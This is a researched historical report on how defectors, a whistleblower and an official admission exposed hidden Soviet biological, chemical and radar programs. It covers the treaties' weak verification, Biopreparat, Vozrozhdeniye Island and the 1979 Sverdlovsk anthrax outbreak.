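# How defectors and insiders exposed hidden Soviet weapons programs

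## What had the Soviet Union promised, and how was compliance checked?

Between 1989 and 1992, four men from inside the Soviet system told outsiders about weapons work that Moscow had denied or kept secret. The scientists Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek had run parts of a biological weapons program. Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute behind a new family of nerve agents, now commonly known as Novichok. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, disclosed that a giant radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk broke an arms control treaty.

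The Soviet state was hard to see into because, for most of its history, it controlled the press and the movements of foreigners, and it put much of its secret weapons work in institutes with civilian names. The usual explanation of how other governments learned about this work, that people succeeded where satellites and official reports failed, fits some weapons better than others. One reason is that Moscow had made very different promises about each weapon and had given outsiders very different means of checking them.

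### The ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. The Soviet Union was a member and, with the United States and Britain, one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep the ratification papers.

Article I bars members from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents or toxins in kinds or amounts that have no peaceful justification. It bans weapons and delivery equipment for such agents outright. Whether members may have the agents therefore depends on their intended use. A plant may grow anthrax bacteria to make vaccines, but not to fill bombs.

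The treaty's members never agreed on how much anthrax was too much for a vaccine plant. The arms control expert Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, pointed out that they also had no duty to declare the agents they held, the laboratories that worked on them, or whether they had ever possessed the weapons. The Soviet Union voluntarily but falsely stated that it had nothing the treaty prohibited. A yearly exchange of data was later agreed in 1986, but it was not legally binding.

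Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, wrote that the American and Soviet negotiators deleted two key provisions of an earlier British draft of the treaty, a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification. He is right about research. The British draft of 10 July 1969, which CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reproduces in full, would have barred research aimed at producing the forbidden agents, and the final treaty has no such clause. Goldblat guesses that the negotiators dropped it because civilian research in biology looks much like military research and nobody can draw a clean line between research and development. Without the clause, a laboratory had a good deal of room to study deadlier strains and describe the work as defensive.

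The British record contradicts Leitenberg on verification, because the 1969 draft had no inspections to delete. When asked about this in Parliament that November, the minister George Thomson said that inspections would have to be too intrusive for many states to accept and would still offer "no guarantee against clandestine production", according to the official parliamentary record (Hansard, 1969). Britain had started from that premise. *The Meaning of ‘Emergency Assistance’* (Zanders, 2018), a history of the negotiations, shows that the Americans objected at first, warning the British in 1968 that they would feel obliged to attack any treaty without verification. By 1971 the Western governments had come to believe that a ban on biological weapons was largely unverifiable and that they should conclude one anyway. Moscow opposed intrusive verification in any case.

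Britain proposed a procedure for handling complaints but failed to get it adopted. A state that believed itself the victim of a biological attack could have gone straight to the UN Secretary-General, who would have investigated without waiting for a vote. Any other complaint, including one about secret production, would have gone to the Security Council first. Fred Mulley, the minister who presented the draft, said the procedures differed because a victim would open its own territory to investigators, whereas an accused state might well refuse.

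On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies submitted their own draft, in which a complaining state could only ask the Security Council to consider its case. Any permanent member, including the Soviet Union, could then veto an investigation. Nigeria's delegate warned of this, and the Dutch argued that experts should establish the facts before the Council made any political judgment, but the Soviet approach largely prevailed. In November 1971 another British minister, Joseph Godber, told Parliament that the final text came from the Soviet redraft. He said the main differences from the British version were that it did not ban use and gave the Secretary-General no role (Hansard, 1971). France abstained when the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 110 votes to none, partly because it considered the international controls inadequate, according to the history that the U.S. Department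 of State published with the treaty's text.

For hidden production, though, the loss probably mattered less than Leitenberg's wording suggests. Even under the British draft, a complaint about a secret Soviet factory would have gone to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The signed treaty also requires the complaining state to submit "all possible evidence" of the breach. Goldblat observed that few states could collect any, and that those that could might stay silent rather than reveal how they got it.

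According to Leitenberg, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons program at the end of 1971, just as the General Assembly was endorsing the treaty. Part of the expanded program went into Biopreparat, a new and nominally civilian organization.

### The limits on missile defense

Six weeks after the BWC opened for signature, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 in Moscow, which limited defenses against incoming nuclear missiles. The two governments reasoned that if neither could defend its whole territory, neither would need to keep building more missiles to overcome the other's defenses. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017), and a 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. It also restricted where each side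 could put new early-warning radars, the rule at issue at Krasnoyarsk.

Unlike the BWC, this treaty specified how the parties would check on each other. Article XII assigns this task to each side's "national technical means of verification", a diplomatic phrase for spy satellites and other remote sensors. In an introductory note to the BWC for the United Nations, the Russian lawyer Tuzmukhamedov (2021) contrasts that treaty with the US-Soviet nuclear agreements of the period. He lists tools for verifying the nuclear agreements, including satellites, seismic sensors and over-the-horizon radar, none of which required access to the other country's territory.

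The treaty also barred each side from interfering with the other's sensors or deliberately concealing things in ways that impeded them. The American physicist Garwin and the Soviet physicist Sagdeev credit the treaty with setting the precedent of openly accepting national technical means and banning interference with them.

If the cameras showed something suspicious, the two governments could take it to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where each supplied information voluntarily. They also reviewed the treaty every five years. Before the third review, Ronald Reagan approved instructions for the American delegates to seek Soviet agreement to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar and another at Gomel (*National Security Decision Directive 313*, in Foreign Relations of the United States). The delegates could ask, argue and publicize their complaints, but they had no inspectors or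 court to back them up.

Satellites were well suited to monitoring this treaty because a large radar takes years to build and stands in the open. Fermenters used to produce biological agents sit indoors, where satellites can't see them. Goldblat concluded that nobody could rely on national technical means, such as satellites, to verify that another country was not developing or producing biological agents.

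### The promises on chemical weapons

Until the 1990s, no treaty prohibited the Soviet Union from making chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war but not their development, production or stockpiling. The promises Moscow made in 1989 and 1990 were to Washington.

Shevardnadze himself signed the first of these undertakings on 23 September 1989 at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, where he and the US secretary of state, James Baker, agreed to exchange data on their chemical weapons and to test methods of verification. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1990) includes this memorandum as an annex. In Phase I, due mostly by the end of 1989, each side gave the total quantity of its chemical weapons, the common name of each agent, and the locations of its storage and production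 sites. It also let the other side visit some facilities that the host selected. Neither side had to identify the laboratories and test sites it had used since 1946 to develop chemical weapons until Phase II.

The two governments did not complete the Phase II data exchange until June 1994, according to the fact sheet *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996). Mirzayanov had gone public by 1992, so he was describing a development institute before Phase II required Moscow to list such places.

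George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev went further on 1 June 1990, agreeing to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. Each country was to begin destruction by the end of 1992 and reduce its stock to 5,000 tons of agent by the end of 2002. The White House (1990) also announced on-site inspections and annual exchanges of data. The halt to production would take effect only once the two governments had formally exchanged their acceptances, and the agreement did not require either to stop developing new agents. The inspections were mainly for declared sites, although the two sides agreed to experiment with "challenge" inspections at undeclared ones.

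The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) closed these gaps on paper. Negotiations took 25 years, according to a US government overview, *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The treaty opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993 and came into force on 29 April 1997. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. They submit declarations, accept routine visits from an international inspectorate, and can demand a challenge inspection of a suspect site in another member's territory. Tuzmukhamedov illustrates the difference in ambition by noting that the entire BWC is barely half as long as Article VIII of the CWC.

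By the time the CWC opened for signature, the Soviet Union no longer existed and Mirzayanov had already gone public. Unlike the biologists, who exposed a clear breach of a treaty in force, he exposed work that no treaty yet prohibited, although the government doing it was negotiating a ban.

### How outsiders could find out

Satellites can show a building, its fences and the trucks that come and go, but not what someone is growing in a tank inside. Signals intelligence, which also works from a distance, is the interception of radio and telephone traffic or of data from weapons tests. It can sometimes reveal what people inside are doing if they discuss it on a channel that someone else can hear and decode.

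A declaration is a state's own report of its facilities or activities. The state can lie, but a declaration gives other governments claims to test, and a false one can later become evidence. An inspection lets foreigners examine a site, but they must first know where it is. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the designers of international nuclear inspections concentrated on declared sites, and that inspectors repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. To find those, inspectors use tips from national intelligence agencies, which have their own satellites and spies.

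Long before 1989, outsiders had learned about Soviet germ weapons from human sources, such as recruited spies, emigrants, prisoners and employees who decided to talk. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, describes how German intelligence officers questioned Soviet prisoners of war after the invasion of 1941, and how two of those officers passed the results to the Americans after being captured in 1945. Some of the information was wrong, but much of it was useful. For the later program, Zilinskas relies heavily on former Biopreparat staff, some of whom defected while others stayed in Russia and published afterward. They could describe their laboratories in detail, but even the managers lacked the clearance to know how the leadership had made its decisions.

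In this report, an insider is anyone who knows about a program directly because they worked in it or had authority over it, whether or not they ever speak. Pasechnik, Alibek and Mirzayanov had worked in their programs, and Shevardnadze was part of the Soviet leadership. They disclosed what they knew in different ways, which affects how far readers should trust them.

A defector, such as Pasechnik or Alibek, leaves for another state and gives its government information. Officials can question a defector for months and compare the answers with other intelligence, but they can also withhold what they learn from the public for years. Defectors depend on their hosts for a home and often an income, which gives them a reason to say what the hosts want to hear.

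Mirzayanov was a whistleblower, someone who reports wrongdoing to the public or to an authority, usually without changing allegiance. He wrote for newspapers in his own country, so both the Russian security services and readers everywhere could judge his claims.

Shevardnadze's disclosure was an official admission, meaning a government's own public statement that it has broken a treaty. Governments seldom confess to breaches they did not commit, so an admission needs less corroboration than a defector's story. But governments choose when to make admissions, and often do so only after others have assembled the evidence. According to Leitenberg, Boris Yeltsin admitted the biological program in 1992 because the United States forced him to.

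| Person | Position | Program | Date | Route | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Pasechnik | Director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad | Biological weapons | October 1989 | Defected to Britain | British government, then the US government |
| Eduard Shevardnadze | Soviet foreign minister | Krasnoyarsk radar | October 1989 | Official admission in a speech | Soviet legislature and the world public |
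| Vil Mirzayanov | Chemist at a state chemical weapons institute in Moscow | New nerve agents (Novichok) | 1991 and 1992 | Whistleblower, through the press | Russian and foreign public |
| Ken Alibek | Former first deputy director of Biopreparat | Biological weapons | 1992 | Defected to the United States | US government, and the public from 1998 |

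## Why did satellites and official declarations miss Biopreparat?

Western governments knew about parts of the Soviet biological weapons program. By the mid-1980s, American analysts had a list of suspect sites and a fairly good idea of how the program worked, but not of how big it was. They had photographed one island but couldn't tell for decades what it was for. They correctly blamed a military plant for killing dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, but couldn't prove it. Satellites help mainly with finding sites, and much less with understanding what a site is for or proving a violation.

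### A weapons program spread across four organizations

Leitenberg told Congress that the ministries of defense, agriculture and health each ran parts of the program, and Biopreparat ran the rest. Together they had 40 to 50 sites for research, development and production, plus a test range on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea.

The Ministry of Defense had the oldest institutes, at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and controlled the stocks of finished agent. The Ministry of Agriculture worked on diseases of livestock and crops. Institutes under the Ministry of Health, including some from a national plague-control network, contributed research. Biopreparat was the newest and largest part. According to the *Russia Biological Overview* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, the whole complex employed around 65,000 people, 30,000 to 40,000 of them at Biopreparat. Biopreparat's main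 institutes included Pasechnik's in Leningrad, one for bacteria at Obolensk and one for viruses at Koltsovo.

At least seven or eight plants existed to supply agent for a future war. Leitenberg estimates that they could have been making thousands of tons of it within a year of being ordered to start. Until then, such a plant could make legal products.

### Why there was so little to photograph

Analysts identify a site in a satellite picture by its signature, a visible feature that only one kind of site has. Missile silos have one, and so do giant early-warning radars, which is how a satellite found the one at Krasnoyarsk. A germ weapons plant has no signature because nearly everything in it also belongs in a factory for vaccines or animal feed.

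Factories full of fermenters were common in the Soviet Union. The country had the world's largest industry for growing single-cell protein, a livestock feed made of microbes. *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), a public booklet from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, put its output at over a million tons a year. In 1985, the CIA also counted more than 75 Soviet institutes and universities doing genetic engineering or related research.

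The forbidden work could be done quickly and indoors. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that a plant could produce anthrax from start to finish in 96 hours. Bacteria multiply so fast that a weapons maker needs to store very few. Under ideal conditions, a microbe that divides every 20 minutes becomes eight in an hour and more than a billion in ten hours.

American analysts understood that a country could have a weapons program without large stores of weapons. According to the CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), a secret interagency memorandum, scattered institutes would hold small "seed" cultures of the new agents until the military needed them. The institutes would then ship the seeds to civilian plants that Moscow had chosen and equipped in advance, and that could probably switch to weapons production in days to weeks.

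The armed forces did keep stockpiles of older agents. NTI reports that the complex made tens to hundreds of tons of anthrax, plague and smallpox a year to maintain them. Even that is a small amount to hide compared with the 5,000 tons of chemical agent that the 1990 chemical weapons agreement would have let each side keep.

The program's managers hid its purpose behind cover stories they called "legends", according to slides by Leitenberg (University of Maryland, 2013). The "open legend" was that an institute did civilian work, and about 15 percent of Biopreparat's work really was civilian. Employees with more access heard the "closed legend", that they were preparing defenses against a biological attack. Only a few were cleared to know that the work was offensive, including 30 of the 4,200 staff at Vector, the virus institute in Koltsovo. Institutes used post office box numbers as addresses,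 and KGB departments inside them handled all communications, which must have left little for foreign eavesdroppers to intercept.

The cover stories may have worked better on foreigners than on the staff. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said that only someone inexperienced could have failed to understand what the work was for. If he was right, far more people could have exposed the program than were cleared to know its purpose, although most had probably never seen a document that proved it.

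### The island in the Aral Sea

Some weapons tests have to happen outdoors. According to Zilinskas, after the Soviets reopened the Vozrozhdeniye range in the 1950s, it was the only place where they ran realistic open-air tests of the full range of their germ weapons. That made it the site where satellites were most likely to detect the program.

A human source, the former German intelligence officer Walter Hirsch, first pointed to the island, reporting in 1951 that the Soviets had held germ weapons trials there in the 1930s. In 1957, American high-altitude photographs showed more than 150 buildings, according to *The Enigma of Soviet BW*, a secret in-house CIA article by Lexow and Hoptman. There were barracks for about 1,400 people and a walled compound that looked like a laboratory. Tracks led south from there to five small sites, each with a tower.

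That looks like a test range, but Lexow and Hoptman pointed out that the photo interpreters had expected to see one and that some details didn't fit. The grids for measuring how an agent spreads were small and unlike those at known proving grounds. The island had no sophisticated airstrip and nowhere to decontaminate aircraft. About 35 buildings stood on a smaller island three miles to the south, directly downwind. The analysts considered and rejected several other explanations, including a prison, a fish-processing plant and a missile site. They were sure only that the place was military. A second set of photographs in 1959 didn't settle the matter.

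The CIA then read too much into its failure to find a large program. Lexow and Hoptman argued that a highly developed Soviet program "should have surfaced" by then, as the nuclear and chemical programs had. Analysts therefore began to assume that the Soviets were doing only limited germ weapons work. But finding nothing is good evidence only if the search would probably have turned something up, and Lexow and Hoptman's own article shows how poor the search was. They did sensibly conclude that the agency needed more "covert penetration", meaning spies.

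In 1971 a field test on the island reportedly caused an outbreak of smallpox in the port of Aralsk. Zilinskas, who dates the accident to 1972, writes that the wind carried the virus to a research ship, where it infected a scientist who took it home. Soviet health authorities kept the outbreak secret, and NTI finds no sign that Western intelligence agencies knew of it at the time. In 1986, 29 years after the first photographs, the Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled the island a "candidate" test site on its map.

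### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In October 1979, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with ties to Soviet émigrés reported that a germ accident somewhere in Russia had killed thousands. The same month, the CIA received an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths at a biological warfare institute in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people near the Ural Mountains. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects 32 documents on what followed. At first, the analysts thought the evidence was too thin to blame illegal weapons.

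As more reports came in, American analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military base called Compound 19, and signs that the defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, had visited the city. American sensors had recorded the emergency, but nobody knew what to look for until émigrés began to talk about it.

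By March 1980 an interagency committee saw a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active weapons program at the Sverdlovsk site. The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* includes the department's own dissent. Its analysts agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence that the plant was still producing.

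Moscow blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on tainted meat. The story was somewhat plausible, since anthrax had existed among the region's animals since before the 1917 revolution and livestock south of the city had died of it. Washington protested six or seven times under Presidents Carter and Reagan, according to Leitenberg's slides. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the treaty, and Sverdlovsk stayed closed to foreigners.

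Much of the argument depended on how long the outbreak had lasted. People fell ill over about six weeks, but specialists thought inhaled anthrax made people sick within two to six days. A single cloud of spores should have caused a short outbreak, while tainted meat could keep infecting people for as long as it was sold. American analysts explained the outbreak's length by proposing both causes, first a cloud and then meat from cattle the cloud had contaminated.

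The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review the evidence. He doubted the official theory. Most of the reports came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and he saw no evidence of the intestinal anthrax that contaminated meat should have caused. An American professor who spoke Russian and was living in the city in April 1979 had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson had also worked on investigations that undermined another charge from the same agencies, that Soviet allies in Southeast Asia were using a toxin known as "yellow rain".

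After Meselson asked again to send independent scientists to Sverdlovsk, Soviet officials invited him to Moscow in 1986 to meet physicians who had treated the victims. Some of those physicians toured the United States in April 1988 and reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 skin infections, with 64 deaths. Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the explanation, and he kept asking for access to the city.

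Einsel (1988), in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a secret memo to the CIA's deputy director, conceded that the Soviet story of contaminated meat was plausible but listed several oddities. Earlier Soviet accounts had mentioned few deaths or none. The whole country normally had about 17 cases of intestinal anthrax a year. Two-thirds of the casualties were male, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. Families share meat, so Einsel thought these statistics fitted an accident near workplaces much better.

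Meselson got into Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and again in August 1993. By then Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, had said publicly that the KGB admitted a military cause. Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) pieced the outbreak together from a government list of 68 dead, grave markers, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with survivors and victims' relatives and friends. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, documents 77 cases, 66 of them fatal.

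Next they worked out where people had been in the first week of April 1979. Of the 66 patients, living and dead, whose home and workplace they knew, 60 had lived, worked or attended classes in a narrow strip about 4 kilometers long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. They dated the exposure from five army reservists who lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes at a neighboring base that week, starting on Monday, 2 April. Airport records show that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and rarely did again that month. Outside the city, livestock had died in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.

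Meselson and his colleagues could also explain why people kept falling ill for so long. Experiments on monkeys had shown that anthrax spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks before causing disease. If everyone inhaled the spores on 2 April, the slowest fatal case took 43 days to develop. A single cloud could therefore account for the whole outbreak without either government's theory about meat. Meselson called the findings "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

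The Russian military did not accept that the anthrax came from its base, Compound 19. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev argued that nobody on the base had fallen ill and that an outbreak caused by a military release would have ended in two or three days. But the government's list of the dead includes five people who lived on the base, and the monkey experiments contradict his claim about timing. He also said that foreign experts had found four strains of anthrax, too many for one accident, but this does not explain why the victims were downwind of the base.

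The amount that had escaped was harder to establish, and it mattered because a small amount could have come from lawful vaccine research. Meselson and his colleagues estimated it from deaths at a ceramics workshop 2.8 kilometers downwind, where about 2 percent of the workers had died. If people differ widely in their resistance, a dose of nine inhaled spores would be enough to kill 2 percent of them, which implies a release of a few milligrams. If everyone is equally susceptible, the release must have been about 150 times larger, or nearly a gram. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which believed that hundreds had died, had put the release at up to 10 kilograms. William Patrick, a veteran of the American germ weapons program, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" when they heard Meselson's figure.

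On the agency's scale, a laboratory accident might release milligrams to grams, and a production accident 50 grams to 300 kilograms. Meselson's estimate was therefore consistent with an innocent explanation, and he and his colleagues wrote that they still didn't know what work had gone on at the compound. People who had worked in the program later revealed that it was an anthrax production plant, where maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter on a vent.

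The intelligence agencies correctly identified the source of the outbreak years before Meselson did. But the émigré who in October 1979 reported 40 to 60 deaths came much closer to the actual toll than the agencies did in 1986.

### What Moscow declared

In 1986, BWC members agreed on a yearly exchange of data, including lists of laboratories that handled very dangerous organisms and reports of unusual disease outbreaks.

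The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Move Toward Pact to Ban Chemical Arms* reported that the Soviet Union named about 20 such laboratories in October 1987. Four were military, including one in Sverdlovsk. Naming the Sverdlovsk facility was a real concession, since the Defense Intelligence Agency had complained only a year earlier that Moscow had never acknowledged it. But the list did not mention anthrax at any of the four. For Sverdlovsk, the omission may have been close to accurate, because the military had shut the production plant soon after the accident and moved the work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

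The 1986 forms covered laboratories but not factories, so Moscow could leave out its reserve plants without lying. But it lied about the main point, describing its biological program as purely defensive in declarations throughout the Gorbachev years, according to the University of Maryland slides.

Other governments could not check the Soviet declarations because the exchange did not include inspections. The Defense Intelligence Agency admitted that peaceful and military research on disease were "virtually indistinguishable". Even a visitor to a listed laboratory would have needed to know how the staff intended to use the results to tell which kind of research it did. The declarations became useful as evidence only once insiders could contradict them.

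In September 1991, the treaty's members expanded the exchange to include declarations of vaccine plants and past weapons programs, in an annex to the United Nations' *Final Document* (1992). Leitenberg calls Russia's 1992 declaration about its past a "débâcle". He said that as of 2013 Russia had never given an account of the Soviet offensive program that met the requirements, despite Yeltsin's admission.

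### What the Western estimates got right

According to NTI, American and British intelligence had identified several possible weapons sites besides Sverdlovsk, including Aksu, Berdsk, Omutninsk, Pokrov and Zagorsk. All but Aksu appear in the lists that Leitenberg compiled decades later, and Berdsk and Omutninsk belonged to Biopreparat. The two countries had therefore found parts of Biopreparat, apparently without realizing what they belonged to. NTI describes the suspected sites as military installations, and its list, which may be incomplete, includes none of Biopreparat's main research institutes.

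The two American assessments from the mid-1980s hold up unevenly against what insiders and historians have since reported.

| Assessment | What it claimed | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1985 | Institutes keep seed cultures while civilian plants wait to produce | Largely right: the program had at least seven or eight reserve plants |
| CIA, 1985 | The new, engineered agents do not yet exist in large quantities | Right: the stockpiles still held only older strains in 1990 |
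| Defense Intelligence Agency, 1986 | Soviet agents include anthrax, plague, tularemia and botulinum toxin | Right: Zilinskas lists all four |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, 1986 | They also include cholera and mycotoxins (poisons from fungi) | Zilinskas does not list cholera, and University of Maryland slides report no production of mycotoxins |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, 1986 | The list of agents omits smallpox | Zilinskas considers smallpox perhaps the most powerful of the early weapons |
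| Defense Intelligence Agency, 1986 | The army's Chemical Troops oversee germ weapons | The General Staff's 15th Directorate ran the military side |

The CIA's description of the reserve plants may not have come from satellites. Censors have blacked out the sources, but the memo's statement that the institutes "reportedly" worked this way suggests that someone had told the agency so. The documents that Wampler and Blanton collected include a September 1992 memo whose writer had spent years gathering information from former Soviet citizens involved in the program. Insiders were probably influencing American estimates well before the famous defections.

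None of this was proof. According to the 1985 memo, the available data did not "incontrovertibly tie" the new agents to the testing that analysts had observed. The Defense Intelligence Agency also opened its public booklet with the yellow rain accusation, which gave skeptics a reason to doubt the rest.

The estimates were furthest off on scale, as Pasechnik showed after he defected in October 1989. The British government did not make this public. In March 1990, when Pasechnik had been in Britain for five months, a member of Parliament asked whether Moscow was reducing its capacity to make chemical and biological weapons. The defense minister Archie Hamilton replied that the Soviet Union belonged to the BWC and "has stated it is in compliance with its obligations" (UK Parliament, *Chemical and Biological Weapons*).

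## What did Vladimir Pasechnik reveal, and how was it checked?

In *Biohazard*, his memoir of the program, Alibek writes that Vladimir Pasechnik was the first scientist to defect from Biopreparat in the 15 years since its founding. Alibek was one of Pasechnik's superiors in 1989, so he could later describe how the defection looked from Moscow. Pasechnik told the British what Biopreparat was for and roughly how it worked. But he had run only one of its institutes, and the British had to decide how far to believe him about the rest.

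### A physicist in a germ weapons program

Pasechnik studied physics in Leningrad, finished at the top of his class and researched the biological uses of polymers, according to his New York Times obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001). In 1974, when he was 37, the Soviet authorities offered him his own laboratory, the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations. It had a staff of 400, an unlimited equipment budget and an official aim of bringing Soviet microbiology up to Western standards, according to the Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*.

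Pasechnik began to doubt that aim when the military posted biological warfare officers to the institute, according to The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001). In his first interview, *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (Urban, 1993), he said nobody ever told him directly why the institute existed. He worked it out from top-secret documents he received at work.

At first Pasechnik continued his work because he thought the Soviet Union had to keep up with similar American work. When he stopped believing that, he tried to move his institute into medicine. The authorities refused to let him test a new compound against cancer and used it in the plague research instead. He told Urban that he defected out of "disgust" and a wish to help stop the program.

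Pasechnik also said he learned only after defecting that a treaty banned the work. According to University of Maryland slides, *Pravda* reported that the treaty had come into force but didn't print its first two articles, which contain the main prohibitions. That makes his claim more plausible, but nobody could check it, and a former weapons scientist had a reason to claim ignorance.

Alibek remembered Pasechnik in a different mood. On one of Alibek's last visits to Leningrad, Pasechnik told him that he was 51, would soon have to retire, and didn't know whether he had accomplished what he wanted. Pasechnik may well have been both disgusted and disappointed.

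### The trip to France

Accounts of how Pasechnik defected disagree. Urban says he defected on a business trip to Britain, while The Irish Times says he did so at a scientific conference. Alibek, who approved the travel, says that a French manufacturer of pharmaceutical equipment had invited Pasechnik to Paris. Saxon says he went to Toulouse to sign contracts. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, writes that he turned up unannounced at the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum, and The Times also reports that he went to the embassy. He almost certainly defected in France, because the version that reached Alibek in Moscow matches most of the Western ones.

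Alibek's account of Pasechnik's last days before defecting is third-hand. The assistant who had traveled with Pasechnik told a deputy director in Leningrad, who told Alibek by telephone. Alibek's office had called the institute directors to a meeting near Moscow, and Pasechnik said he would fly home a day early, on Friday, to prepare. That morning the assistant found him on his bed, fully dressed, with cigarette butts all over the floor, although Pasechnik didn't smoke. Pasechnik hugged him and used the Russian word for a final goodbye. When the assistant landed in Moscow the next day, Pasechnik's wife was waiting at the airport. She and the children eventually joined Pasechnik in Britain.

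British intelligence took a few hours to verify Pasechnik's identity and then flew him to a safe house in England. Officers later told Alibek that it was an old house on the coast.

### What he could know

Pasechnik's questioners included Christopher Davis of the Defence Intelligence Staff and David Kelly, a microbiologist from the British defense laboratory at Porton Down. Davis recalled in a PBS Frontline interview, *Dr. Christopher Davis*, that his heart sank at the first message about what Pasechnik was saying, because it implied that the Soviet program was "strategic". A strategic weapon can decide a war rather than just help win a battle, for instance by spreading plague or smallpox through an enemy's cities. The debriefing took months, and the British brought in the Americans very early.

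Pasechnik knew his own institute firsthand. Because it was in the middle of a city, it used harmless vaccine strains and concentrated on equipment and methods, including research on spreading germs from cruise missiles. He also knew what Biopreparat's council had discussed, and told Urban that in 1984 it ordered "very intensive work with plague strains" from the following year, and that it talked about releasing plague in a foreign city and denying responsibility.

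Pasechnik had less direct knowledge of the institutes at Koltsovo and Obolensk, which did the dangerous work that his own laboratory could not. Obolensk also supplied his vaccine strains. Zilinskas interviewed Biopreparat scientists years later and found that some had also picked up information from military colleagues, at work or while relaxing. A defector could repeat such information in good faith and still be wrong.

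Pasechnik knew only part of the program. Alibek writes that he and his colleagues took comfort from Pasechnik never having been personally involved in weapons production, since much of what he could say would be "hearsay at best". In 2006 Zilinskas wrote that the defectors had described only the nominally civilian side, not the military's own institutes. Like other Biopreparat managers, Pasechnik also did not see how decisions were made at the top. When he told Urban that many high-ranking officials must have known what Biopreparat was for, he was inferring this from its size and budget.

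Some later accounts credit the program with more than Pasechnik did. The Irish Times obituary says the Soviets could produce a "super plague" in quantity by 1987, but Pasechnik told Urban the experiments to make plague resistant to antibiotics had not succeeded by the time he left in 1989. He also doubted that germ-filled shells would be much use on a battlefield, since the fighting might be over before anyone fell ill.

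The Soviet program was "strategic" in its choice of contagious diseases and in its potential targets, which included European cities, but the evidence doesn't show that it could hit most of the United States. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, wrote that the Soviets had intercontinental missiles with plague warheads ready to launch before 1985. Leitenberg told Congress that no evidence of any such warhead had turned up, and that the bombers meant to carry Soviet germ weapons couldn't reach any part of the United States except Alaska.

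### Was the program ten times larger than the West had thought?

Many accounts give the figure, and CounterVortex's *Biopreparat*, an article on a political website, attributes it to Pasechnik himself. But he had no way of knowing what Western experts believed before he met them. If anyone made the comparison, it was probably one of his debriefers.

But Davis doesn't give the "ten times" figure in either his interview or his 1999 paper. Neither does Urban, nor Kelly (2002) in *The Trilateral Agreement*, a history of the attempts to inspect the Soviet sites. Calling the program ten times larger than expected requires an earlier estimate of its size, and none of the three mentions one. The figure therefore has no known calculation behind it, and the safest reading is that the program was much larger than expected.

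The size of the program is uncertain. Urban reported in 1993 that Biopreparat had 25,000 employees. Davis put the total at 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 people at its height, with another 15,000 in the military institutes. His 52 sites include workshops, garages and cover operations.

Davis says that British defense intelligence already knew "quite a lot of the bones" of the Soviet program before Pasechnik defected. But specialists lacked details about the weapons and struggled to get others to take the threat seriously. In 1979 a senior British official had called it "nebulous", and many people believed that the United States had given up germ weapons because they didn't work.

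Pasechnik changed minds because he could explain what Biopreparat was really for and that its work was intended for more than battlefield use. According to Kelly, only his defection made the intelligence credible enough to get senior policymakers' attention.

### The first checks

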